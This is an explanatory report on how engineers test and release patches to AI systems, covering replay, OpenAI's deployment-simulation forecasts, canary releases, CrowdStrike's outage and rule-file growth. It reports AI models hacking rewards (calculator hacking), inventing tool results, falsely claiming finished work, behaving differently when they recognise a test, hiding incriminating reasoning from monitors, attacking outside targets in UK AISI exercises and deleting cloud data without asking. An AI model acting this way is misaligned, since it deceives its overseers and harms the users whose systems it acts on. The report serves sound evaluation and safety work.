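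Finally, a set of cases becomes a less reliable test as it is reused. If 83 useless patches each had a 5% chance of passing, about four would get through. Wang, Xia and colleagues acknowledge that their significance test controls the error for one comparison, not for a long series on the same cases. Huawei's system also gives the model that writes patches a summary of why earlier ones failed, sometimes with the key scores. This helps the model avoid repeating a mistake, but may teach it to fit the test cases. Kang and colleagues kept their saved cases hidden for this reason. Engineers can hide part of the set too, and regularly replace some of the cases.

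### Choosing which cases to replay

A random sample of past cases is a poor test of a narrow patch. If a new rule affects 1% of requests, only about five of 500 random cases will involve it. *Learning Globally Reusable Skills for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a method that retrieves past cases in which the agent used the skill being changed, since these are the most likely to reveal a regression. A new rule has no such history, but engineers can look for old cases that meet its conditions. For a rule about restricted files, they could replay every recent email in which the assistant sent a restricted file to an outsider.

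The replay set still needs some random cases, because a patch can affect requests that seem unrelated to it. It also has to be large enough to reveal the damage a patch does. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) describes a check that replays at most three failures and two protected successes. A patch that broke 10% of the working cases would leave both successes intact 81% of the time.

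A test set chosen to expose regressions will contain a higher proportion of difficult cases than ordinary traffic does. Its failure rate is useful for comparing two versions, but predicting how often a model will misbehave in use requires a representative sample.

### Replaying with recorded tool results

Replaying an agent is harder than replaying a search because the agent acts on the world. A replay could send a supplier the same email again, and the files the agent read last month may have changed since. One solution is to rerun the model but give it the recorded results of its earlier tool calls.

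*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) calls this mock replay. In its example, an agent at Oracle investigates a database outage. The agent rules out a fault in the network's address system, finds that one server has stopped accepting connections, and traces the problem to a lack of memory. In a mock replay, an agent with a new prompt or model receives the same tool results without touching the live database. A report then shows whether it draws the same conclusion at each step and reaches the same diagnosis. Vispute and Kadam plan to try the method on 50 incidents but have not yet reported results.

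Replaying recorded results works as long as the patched agent makes the same tool calls. If it decides to inspect a different server, the record may contain no result for that call. A recorded result can also be wrong for a call that looks the same. *MM-VeriAgent* (2026) explains that recorded results stay valid for tools whose output depends only on the current request. For a tool whose output also depends on earlier actions, such as a command line, they are valid only if the whole history of calls matches.

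Even an unpatched agent often acts differently when it runs the same case again. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), agents scored 0.87 on average for repeating the same sequence of tools but only 0.69 for repeating the details of each call, such as the search terms. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) ran one agent three times on each of 50 data problems. The agent reached the same decision all three times on 84% of the problems but used the same sequence of tools on only 26%. A replay that compared only the final decisions would miss most of this variation, including differences in whether the agent notified a person.

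*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured how quickly a recorded run stops being valid after a change. The experiment stopped coding agents partway through a task, rebuilt their working environment and let a different model continue. When the switch came early, the new model's first action differed from the recorded one in 74% to 77% of cases. Only 3% to 8% of the recorded steps after the switch were still valid. When the same model continued, it often diverged from its own record too, though less. Gonuguntla also used recorded runs to predict whether the switched agents would solve their tasks. The prediction was wrong in all five cases where either the prediction or the real outcome was a success.

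These results probably exaggerate the problem for a typical prompt patch, which changes an agent less than replacing its model does. The models were also small and solved at most 3% of the tasks before any switch. But if a patch is meant to change the agent's next action, the patched agent will diverge from the record at that action.

One way around this is to use the record only up to the change. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) does this with cut-point replay. In one example, a customer asks to trade about $1,000 of stock, and the agent sells 1,000 shares worth about $190,000. The fix limits the size of the order. Chronicle replays the model's recorded decision to sell, then runs the trading tool live with the new limit. If it replayed the tool's recorded result too, the test would show the same bad sale whether or not the limit worked. If the new run performs a recorded step a different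 number of times than the original did, Chronicle raises an error instead of continuing with results that no longer fit.

Cut-point replay gave the right verdict on all six of Chawla and Koul's incidents. When they made 192 small changes to the fixes, replay caught every change that let the recorded unsafe action through. However, they wrote the incidents, fixes and tests together, and the incidents were short and used a simulated model. The results therefore show that the mechanism works, but they are little evidence of how often it would catch faults in practice.

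Replay works best for guardrails. The manufacturer's engineers could replay the assistant's recorded attempt to send the spreadsheet and check that the new guardrail blocks it. To see what the assistant does after the block, they would have to run the model live. For a prompt patch, they have to run nearly everything live, preferably with copies of the mailbox and files that they reset after each case. If a call has no match in the record, they should count the case as unresolved, not as a pass.

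### Scoring the cases that should change

Engineers may want to fill gaps in a record by having a language model guess what a tool would have returned. *CTE-Bench* (Zhang, 2026) tests a closely related skill on ordinary software services, such as a bank ledger and a shopping cart. Each of its 255 scenarios gives a model the service's code, some past calls and responses, and a small change to the code or stored data. The model must then predict the responses to 40 further calls.

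Overall accuracy is misleading in these results because the change affects only 2,476 of the 10,200 responses. Repeating what the unchanged service would have returned is right for 75.7% of all calls, but for none of the affected ones. All four language models scored lower than this method overall, but they scored between 54% and 62% on the affected responses when they could see the correct answers to earlier calls.

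In one scenario, the change makes a service reject requests for an amount of 1. Six of the 40 responses differ as a result. Three are rejections, and three differ because the rejections left the service's counters at different values. Repeating the old responses scores 85% on this scenario but gets all six of the changed responses wrong.

The models also did badly when they had to fill gaps using their own earlier predictions. They got only 25% to 33% of the affected responses right and typically made their first mistake by the third call. They weren't the strongest models of late 2026, and most ran without extended reasoning, although extended reasoning raised one model's scores considerably in a separate test. Until stronger models do much better, a real tool running on a copy of the data is a safer substitute.

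A patch's overall score can mislead engineers in the same way. Suppose they replay 1,000 of the assistant's emails, and the patch should change its behavior in 20 of them. A patch that did nothing would still get 980 right, a score of 98%. The engineers should report the 20 and the 980 separately, as Huawei does with its target and background queries. Khatchadourian advises specifying before the test which decisions should stay the same and which may change. Otherwise an engineer can too easily explain a regression afterward as an intended effect.

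## Simulating a deployment before a changed model is released

A deployment simulation estimates how often a changed system will misbehave in ordinary use, which a replay of chosen cases can't show. Testers take a representative sample of past conversations, have the candidate model write new responses to them, and count the bad ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) compared such forecasts with the models' behavior after release. The paper tested new versions of a model, not small automated patches, so only some of its findings apply to patches.

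### From past conversations to a checked forecast

The method has five steps:

1. **Sample.** Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message, which gives a prefix, and discard the rest.
2. **Regenerate.** Have the candidate model write the next response to each prefix, in an environment as close to production as possible.
3. **Audit.** Have software search the new responses for kinds of misbehavior that nobody is tracking yet.
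4. **Forecast.** Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grading instructions for each kind, and count. The share of bad responses is the forecast.
5. **Check.** After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model. Compare the rates, the direction of each change, and whether the audit missed anything.

The data came from four releases of the "Thinking" models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, about 1.3 million conversations in all.

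| Model | Dates of the conversations | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 7 to November 11, 2025 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 12 to December 9, 2025 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 to January 31, 2026 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 12 to 26, 2026 | 700,000 |

The researchers removed identifying information and used only ChatGPT conversations that users allow OpenAI to learn from. They excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the results provide little evidence about failures like the one involving the manufacturer's spreadsheet.

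GPT-5 Thinking graded the responses for 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as claiming to have finished a task when it wasn't done. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalized their forecasts after the model's release but before they looked at the outcomes.

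### Predicting the direction of large changes

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. The first keeps every rate the same as the previous model's. The second uses OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", past requests that the company chose because they had made a model misbehave. These prompts cover only nine kinds of disallowed content.

For those nine kinds of misbehavior, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 over the three releases after GPT-5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the challenging prompts correctly predicted the direction of seven (54%). Across all 20 kinds, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the changes this large.

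Three of the challenging prompts' six wrong predictions were about extremism. No model gave a bad response to the extremism prompts, so they predicted no change at each release and were wrong every time. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten comparisons and the challenging prompts in seven. This still favors simulation, as does the fact that a fixed set of hard prompts stops being informative once every model passes it, but ten comparisons are not many.

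The forecasts and the observed rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get, because some kinds of misbehavior are always far more common than others, and any forecast that reflects this will correlate well. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation's forecast and 0.87 for a forecast that just repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

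### No better overall than assuming no change

Williams and colleagues had registered a stricter test in advance. It scores a forecast *p* for one kind of misbehavior by

$$L(p) = -\big[\hat\theta \log p + (1-\hat\theta)\log(1-p)\big],$$

where θ̂ is the share of real responses that showed the misbehavior. A lower score is better, and the best possible forecast is *p* = θ̂. The simulation scored better than the no-change forecast on 11 of the 20 kinds, but its average score was slightly worse. The *p*-value was 0.66, so the study gives no evidence of an overall advantage.

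Common misbehavior dominates this average, and a few large errors decided the result. The table shows some of the rates per 100,000 responses.

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2 observed | GPT-5.4 forecast | GPT-5.4 observed | Better forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating facts that its own reasoning contradicts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | No change |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | Simulation |
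| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | No change |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | Simulation |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | Simulation |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | No change |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misreport its tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2. Its wrong predictions about invented facts and calculator hacking outweighed that success.

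Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation beat the no-change forecast on eight of the 11 kinds of misbehavior whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and on only three of the other nine. But a team deciding on a release doesn't know which rates will change, only where the simulation's forecast differs from the last measured rate. For GPT-5.4, the two differed by a factor of at least 1.5 for eight kinds of misbehavior, and the rate moved in the predicted direction for five of them.

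In the other three cases (invented facts, harassment and calculator hacking), the simulation predicted a fall, but the rate rose. With harassment, most of the error came from comparing a simulated rate with a real one. Simulating both models gave 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, almost no change, and the real rate rose by only 13%. Engineers should therefore simulate the old system as well as the new one, for the same reason they should rerun both versions in a replay.

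The results also shifted as the researchers improved the simulation and corrected mistakes:

| Version of the forecasts | *p* against no change | *p* against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered before release, March 6 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Improved simulation, April 20, outcomes still unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Errors corrected after seeing the outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

One of the errors put GPT-5.2's rate of invented facts at 74 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look much worse than it was. Williams and colleagues disclose all of this and say that the last comparison with the challenging prompts shouldn't count as confirmation. The forecasts that existed on release day did not beat either alternative at the usual 5% significance level.

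### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. OpenAI classifies this as reward hacking, in which a model learns behavior that scores well in training but isn't what the developers wanted. For example, a grader might give credit for any answer that seems to be based on a search, without checking what the model searched for.

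The forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. It implied a large fall from GPT-5.2's rate, but the actual rate tripled. Williams and colleagues write that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

Calculator hacking is also the study's main evidence that a simulation can reveal new faults. The researchers' automated audit found the behavior in a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1, so they conclude that the audit would have caught it before release. But they already knew about calculator hacking when they ran the audit, and it had the highest rate of any misaligned behavior in GPT-5.1. They call the result limited evidence, based on one fairly prevalent behavior.

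The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehavior. The researchers had predicted that no new kind would occur in more than about 0.003% of responses. Their test of this prediction assumes that the audit detects any new kind that appears at least ten times in the sample, but one known example isn't enough to establish that.

A simulation that doesn't match real deployment can underestimate how often a known fault occurs, as happened with GPT-5.4, and it can also cause an audit to miss a new fault. If calculator hacking had been new in that model, 200,000 simulated conversations at the forecast rate would have contained only three or four cases, well below the ten that the researchers assumed an audit would need.

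### Separating the two sources of error

A forecast can fail because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because people use the new model differently from the old one. Let *r*(5.4 → 5.2) be the rate when GPT-5.4 answers prefixes from GPT-5.2's conversations, *r*(5.4 → 5.4) the rate when it answers prefixes from its own, and *r*(5.4) the real rate after release. Then

$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

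The first factor on the right measures the effect of the changed conversations, since everything else is the same, and the second measures the effect of the environment. If the first is 2 and the second is 0.5, the forecast looks perfect only because the two errors cancel.

The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had matched real deployment perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The calculator-hacking forecast was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated responses with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT's users, a mismatch they have since corrected. Tools are harder to simulate, because a web search today may not return what it returned last month.

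Changes in traffic matter less but still have some effect. Misbehavior rates often varied more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next, though changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. The researchers sampled conversations from the whole of each earlier deployment, but they now think the most recent conversations would probably have given better forecasts.

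### Whether models recognize the test

Models can behave better when they recognize a test, and OpenAI reports that this awareness has already affected alignment test results. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a survey of the evidence, lists making tests resemble deployment as one remedy. A simulation built from real conversations does this almost automatically.

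Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to compare real conversations, simulated ones and traditional evaluations such as coding benchmarks and mathematics exams. A separate copy of the model read each transcript and judged whether it came from a test. Other monitors searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspected a test or was thinking about how someone would oversee or grade it. The 5.1% figure for simulated conversations comes from OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

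| Measure | Real conversations | Simulated conversations | Traditional evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector judges it a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.12% | Within 2.6 times the real rate | 0.84–76.0% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | Within 2.6 times the real rate | 1.2–26.8%, alignment tests only |

The detector relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of its mistakes on real conversations involved people who were informally testing the model or wanted help with schoolwork. The first row measures how recognizable a transcript is to a model asked to look for tests. The other two rows are much lower because a model that can spot a test when asked won't necessarily think about whether it is being tested while working.

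The advantage is smaller for agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in simulated coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate was 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Odd tool behavior may be one trigger. In the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one participant writes that models suspect a test when they encounter tool errors or unexpected file changes, and that both also happen in real use.

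### Simulating an agent's tools

An agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and once it does something new, there are no recorded results to give it. Letting an unreleased model use live systems could cause the damage that the simulation is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model write the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, with GPT-5.5 as the agent and GPT-5.4 simulating the tools.

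A model that invents tool results from nothing makes many mistakes, so the researchers gave it four aids:

- the original session, so that an identical call can get the identical result, including any temporary failure
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it can run commands
- a searchable database of past tool calls and responses
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, they showed GPT-5.4 a real continuation and a simulated one in random order and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had no aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from a judge that couldn't tell the difference. Each aid helped on its own, and the benefits added up. This worked better than the attempts in *CTE-Bench* to predict a changed service's responses, probably because the simulator has a copy of the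 code and can run many commands instead of guessing their results.

A score near 50% can also mean that the judge is bad at telling simulated sessions from real ones. In later tests with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, simulated sessions passed as real 42% of the time when GPT-5.6 Sol was the agent and 42.6% when GPT-6 Astra was. The agents had also changed, so the drop can't be attributed to the judge alone, but each new model needs its own realism check.

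When GPT-5.4 reran its own sessions with simulated tools, it also took each kind of misaligned action at a rate similar to that in real internal use.

### Later forecasts and related tests

OpenAI has used deployment simulation for several models since the study. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) called the method "still experimental" and warned of sometimes significant biases. Checking the forecasts after release has also proved hard to keep up. By the time GPT-5.6 came out, the software had changed so much that OpenAI could not fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with the outcomes.

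The same system card predicts that GPT-5.6 Sol will make about 30% fewer false claims of completed work in ChatGPT than GPT-5.5. The company counted a change as significant if it had less than a 10% probability of arising by chance, and did not correct for the number of comparisons. Across 20 kinds of misbehavior, about two would meet that threshold by chance even if none had changed. The simulation also showed no calculator hacking, but this result is less convincing because the previous study badly underestimated that behavior.

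The forecast for coding agents was more accurate. It predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take serious unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, and OpenAI saw increases similar in size to those predicted when it monitored its staff's use of the model. Some of the prefixes came from sessions with a near-final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast was not based entirely on the old model's traffic.

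A monitor raised 34 serious flags for GPT-6 Astra in 54,218 simulated coding tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. That gap is too large to be chance, and it remained when OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of a test. But the monitor relies on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information there. Some of the drop in flags may therefore have occurred because the monitor missed more misbehavior.

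A model that rarely misbehaves in ordinary work may still do so often in unusual situations. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other language models simulated all the tools. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so the institute is unsure how well these rates predict its behavior on real systems.

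### Auditing with public conversations

Outsiders don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can simulate a deployment with public ones. *WildChat* contains a million conversations that people agreed to share in exchange for free use of ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5-series models answer 100,000 of them and compared the models' rates of misbehavior with their rates after release.

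The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They were right about which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. Outside auditors usually can't read a model's reasoning either. For deceptive behavior, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 3.1 when the reasoning was hidden from the grader and 2.5 when it wasn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

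Old chat data is much worse at predicting how agents will misbehave. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that prediction errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehavior most connected with tools and longer tasks as for the rest. About two-thirds of the conversations in their sample had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. Even so, these conversations, which took place years before GPT-5.1 existed, triggered calculator hacking in it at about the same rate as real use did.

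Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four developers by how often GPT-5.4 Thinking found anything misaligned in their answers to 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial high-stakes conversations, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. The agreement is surprising because the tests are very different. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether it arises because ordinary chats reveal something about behavior in dangerous situations or because Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary faults. They also acknowledge that GPT-5.4 Thinking might favor models from OpenAI, its own developer.

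### Failures too rare to sample

A simulation can only reveal failures that occur in its sample. If a failure occurs in a share *q* of conversations, the probability that it appears at least once among *n* of them is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million conversations has about a 9.5% chance of producing it at least once.

| How often the failure occurs | 10,000 conversations | 100,000 conversations | 1 million conversations |
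|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 10,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Once in 200,000 | 4.9% | 39% | 99.3% |
| Once in 10 million | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

The rarest of these failures occurs once in 10 million conversations, so a test would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of producing it even once. The audit might also miss a single occurrence. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure anything rarer than once in 200,000 messages. In a service with 100 million conversations a day, this failure would occur about ten times daily.

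Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the oversampling. Suppose 1% of the manufacturer's emails involve restricted files, and the assistant leaks one in 1,000 of those, or one in 100,000 of all emails. A random sample of 10,000 emails would contain a leak about 10% of the time. A sample of 10,000 emails with restricted files would contain about ten leaks, and multiplying the measured rate by 0.01 gives the rate for all emails. The correction works only if the engineers know where the failures occur. The sample would miss leaks from restricted files that someone forgot to label.

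### What carries over to patches

Engineers can run the patched system on recent prefixes whether the patch is a prompt line, a guardrail or new weights. But they must run the whole system. OpenAI's ChatGPT estimates for GPT-5.5 covered only the model, without the other safeguards around it, and a simulation like that would not show the effect of a guardrail patch.

Some sources of error should be smaller when simulating a patch than when simulating a new model. A patched assistant keeps the same users and tools, so its recent conversations are a better guide to its next ones. Comparing simulations of the patched and unpatched systems on the same prefixes should also cancel some of the environment's bias. Williams and colleagues did not test either expectation on patches.

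Small effects are the main obstacle. For a change in a rate from *p*₁ to *p*₂ to be twice its standard error, each version needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{4(p_1+p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

responses when both rates are low. Detecting a rise in harassment from 10 to 15 per 100,000 would take about 400,000 responses from each version, plus the grading. Detecting a rise in wrongly blocked emails from 1% to 1.5% would take about 4,000. A company with 2,000 emails a day could gather enough for the second test in two days but would need more than six months for the first.

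Simulating every small patch is therefore practical only for catching common faults such as over-blocking. To catch rarer faults, engineers can simulate several accumulated patches together and compare the result with the same older version each time. This would also expose gradual decline that acceptance tests of individual patches can miss.

Patches for agents are also harder to test this way, because the simulation regenerates only the next response and takes the earlier part of each conversation from the old system. If a new guardrail blocks an email, the simulation stops before the user can reword the request or the agent can try a file-sharing link instead. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but those experiments concerned new models rather than patches. Testing a patch meant to change what an agent does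 over several steps requires simulating more than the next response.

The list of tracked faults matters as much for a patch as for a new model. The study's list of 20 kinds of fault doesn't include sycophancy as such, which GPT-4o's tests missed. A simulation using it would have measured some related behavior, such as encouraging emotional dependence, and left the rest to the audit. A team that patches its assistant to be friendlier should add flattery to the list before running the simulation.

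## Releasing, monitoring and withdrawing patches

A patch that has passed replay and simulation can still fail in real use, so engineers often start with a canary release, in which a small share of traffic gets the patch and the share grows only if nothing goes wrong. The manufacturer could give a new guardrail to 5% of its staff on Monday, 25% on Wednesday and everyone the following week.

Choosing those people at random lets the engineers compare them with their colleagues over the same days, so a busy week doesn't look like an effect of the patch. But a random 5% may not include any of the company's lawyers, who often send restricted contracts to clients. The engineers should add some people from each group that the patch is likely to affect.

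### What to watch and when to roll back

The engineers should watch for the original fault and other forms it could take. They should also count refusals, unfinished tasks, delays and cases where someone gave up on the assistant and sent the file by hand. They should include at least one measure that the patch wasn't designed to improve.

Engineers should decide before the release what result will make them withdraw the patch, because it is tempting to explain away bad results afterward. Suppose the assistant normally wrongly blocks 1% of emails. The engineers agree to roll back the patch if they find six or more wrong blocks among the first 200 emails in the canary group.

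| True share wrongly blocked after the patch | Chance of a rollback |
|---|---|
| 1% (no change) | 1.6% |
| 2% | 21% |
| 5% | 94% |

This rule catches a large mistake but would usually miss a doubling. The engineers could collect more emails before widening the release, or accept more false alarms. For severe faults they need a stricter condition, such as rolling back after a single leaked file.

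Engineers also need a practical way to roll back a patch. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o update. If engineers have released other patches since the faulty one, removing only that patch may leave a combination that nobody has tested. It is safer to return to the last complete version that passed its tests, then add the other patches back.

### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

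CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, staged the release of its ordinary software but not of its fast protective updates, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Its Falcon program runs inside Windows and watches for attacks. New versions go to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. The fast updates, called Rapid Response Content, are small files of detection rules, which CrowdStrike describes as configuration data, not code.

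At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, the company released a file with two new rules. One of them crashed Windows, and the outage The Hacker News (2024) described affected millions of devices. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the fault got past the company's checks:

1. The definition for this type of rule listed 21 input fields, but the program supplied only 20.
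2. The 12 automated test cases used a wildcard in field 21, meaning that any value would match. The program therefore never tried to read the missing input.
3. Four earlier rules of this type also had the wildcard and worked normally, which increased the company's confidence.
4. One of the July rules required a specific value in field 21. The software that validated new rules assumed that all 21 inputs existed, and approved it.
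5. Falcon tried to read the missing input, reached past the end of its data and crashed the computer.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that hadn't yet received it but not those that had already crashed. The number of Windows installations online didn't return to about 99% of its usual level until July 29.

The July update was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, so delaying it by a few hours would probably have done little harm. The usual reason for skipping a staged release, that attackers won't wait, was therefore probably weak in this case. Even a short canary release would very likely have exposed the crash, which came the next time Windows sent Falcon a certain kind of notification. CrowdStrike has since added canary testing, wider release in stages with a waiting period after each, and more control for customers over when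 they receive rules. It also tests every field with a specific value.

Much of this applies to AI behavior, because a prompt line or guardrail rule is also a small piece of text that can look safer than a software update and can reach every user at once. Past successes are weak evidence that a rule will work when it uses a condition for the first time. Engineers should also test a rule in the program that will apply it, because a separate validator may rely on a wrong assumption.

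Canary releases may work less well for AI behavior than for conventional software, because a slight increase in flattery or forgetfulness can go unnoticed for weeks, whereas a crash is obvious within minutes. Behavior patches therefore need longer canary releases and closer inspection.

### Automatic rollback in ANNEAL

*ANNEAL* (Hakim, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that releases and withdraws its own patches. The agent plans tasks, such as booking a hotel, from a set of formal steps, each with conditions that must hold before it runs. When a step keeps failing, a language model proposes a small edit. For example, if a booking fails because the company's card is blocked, the edit might add a check for blocked cards.

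Each edit gets a score for plausibility, consistency, usefulness and risk. Two checks can then reject it whatever its score. The first rejects edits that would enable a prohibited action or weaken a required condition. The second rejects edits when the cause of the failure is too uncertain or the effects would spread too far. High-risk or low-scoring edits go to a person. The rest go through up to eight trial runs in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system. Hakim and colleagues call this a canary test, but it involves no real users, so it is closer to replay than to a canary release.

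ANNEAL saves a provenance record for each accepted edit, with its source, the failure that prompted it, the reason, the time and the steps needed to undo it. It then tracks the edit with a trust score:

$$\rho = \frac{s+2}{s+f+3},$$

where *s* is the number of successes and *f* the number of failures. A new edit starts at 2/3. If the score is below 0.3 over ten tasks, the system rolls the edit back.

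After ten tasks, the score's denominator is 13, so the score falls below 0.3 only if at least nine tasks fail. The table shows how often edits of different quality would pass eight sandbox runs, and how often ten tasks in use would trigger a rollback. It assumes that each run either succeeds or fails outright.

| Share of tasks on which the edit fails | Chance of passing the sandbox runs | Chance of a rollback after ten tasks |
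|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | Under 0.001% |
| 20% | 50% | Under 0.001% |
| 50% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| 90% | Under 0.001% | 74% |

An edit that fails on one task in five has an even chance of being released, and the rollback rule will almost never remove it. The rule mainly removes edits that worked in the sandbox but failed almost completely in use.

Two details make it weaker still. ANNEAL counts a person's approval as five successes, so an approved edit that never worked would stay in place until its sixteenth failure. If the counts run over an edit's whole life, as the formula suggests, an edit with 100 past successes would need 238 failures in a row before being removed. A score based only on recent tasks would respond much faster. Comparing the failure rate with the rate before the edit, instead of with a fixed number, would also help.

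Hakim and colleagues' experiments don't test the rollback rule, because no rollback occurred in the reported runs. They show that the edits work on the faults they target. In simulated tasks designed to repeat a fault, the fault stopped recurring after one edit. With competing agents, it still appeared in 72% to 100% of later tasks, though those agents often worked around it and completed the tasks. In a check for regressions, Hakim and colleagues' agent completed all 30 unrelated or valid tasks both before and after the edits.

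### Why patches pile up

A patch that is still in place after its first weeks is often never removed. In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, Chakrabarti (2026) tracked 247,694 instructions in rule files for coding agents through the histories of 1,867 software projects. The number of instructions in a file grew by 226% on average over its lifetime.

About two-thirds of the instructions that disappeared were removed in rewrites that cut at least three-quarters of a file at once. The files then started growing again. In 52 files that Chakrabarti examined closely, growth rose from 2.8% per update before the rewrite to 4.8% after it. Apart from rewrites, the chance of someone deleting an instruction halved about every three updates to the file.

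Chakrabarti attributes this to maintainers forgetting why they added an instruction. Adding one is easy, but deleting it risks bringing back a fault that nobody remembers. Removing instructions one at a time to test them can miss this risk, because two instructions may prevent the same fault, which would return only if both were removed. The median file has 39 instructions, which can be combined in about 550 billion ways.

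It is also possible that maintainers delete the bad instructions early and the useful ones remain. A statistical model based on this idea fitted the data poorly, but the project histories can't rule it out completely.

Chakrabarti proposes adding a comment to each instruction that records the failure that led to it. Maintainers can read the comment, but the agent never sees it. In an artificial test, models maintained prompts over 51 rounds without knowing the full requirements. Prompts without comments ended 211% larger than the reference version, while those with comments ended only 1.4% larger. Both met 44% of the hidden requirements, compared with about 86% for the reference.

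A smaller test used rule files from 11 real projects. The projects' own rewrites had cut the average file from 111 instructions to 27, and the share of requirements met fell from 42.1% to 37.5%. A model given reconstructed comments cut the average file only to 92 instructions but raised the share to 44.2%. Without comments, the same kind of model removed fewer instructions, and the share fell to 37.6%.

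Researchers disagree about how much a long rule file hurts. Chakrabarti cites evidence that models follow instructions less reliably as the number of instructions grows. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) cites an experiment with 1,650 sessions that found no significant effect of a file's length, order or contradictions. If length alone does little harm, the main reason to prune is to remove rules that are wrong or outdated.

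### Fixes that cause faults, and rules that outlive them

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also spent six weeks recording what happened to the fixes in one set of rules. The system was a personal collection of notes and scripts for job applications, language study and paperwork, which three AI agent tools edited daily. The log contains 118 failures, including 48 in which a document had gone out of date, though audits on a single day found 35 of those 48.

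Several fixes caused new trouble:

- A guardrail against dangerous commands blocked a harmless edit that only quoted one. The same false positive returned weeks later.
- That guardrail also missed a forbidden command when extra options came before it.
- A timer meant to keep files up to date ran while agents were working, and set their unsaved changes aside 197 times. Some of these interruptions caused conflicts between files.
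- An agent removed a personal identifier from a file, then wrote the identifier into the log entry about its removal.

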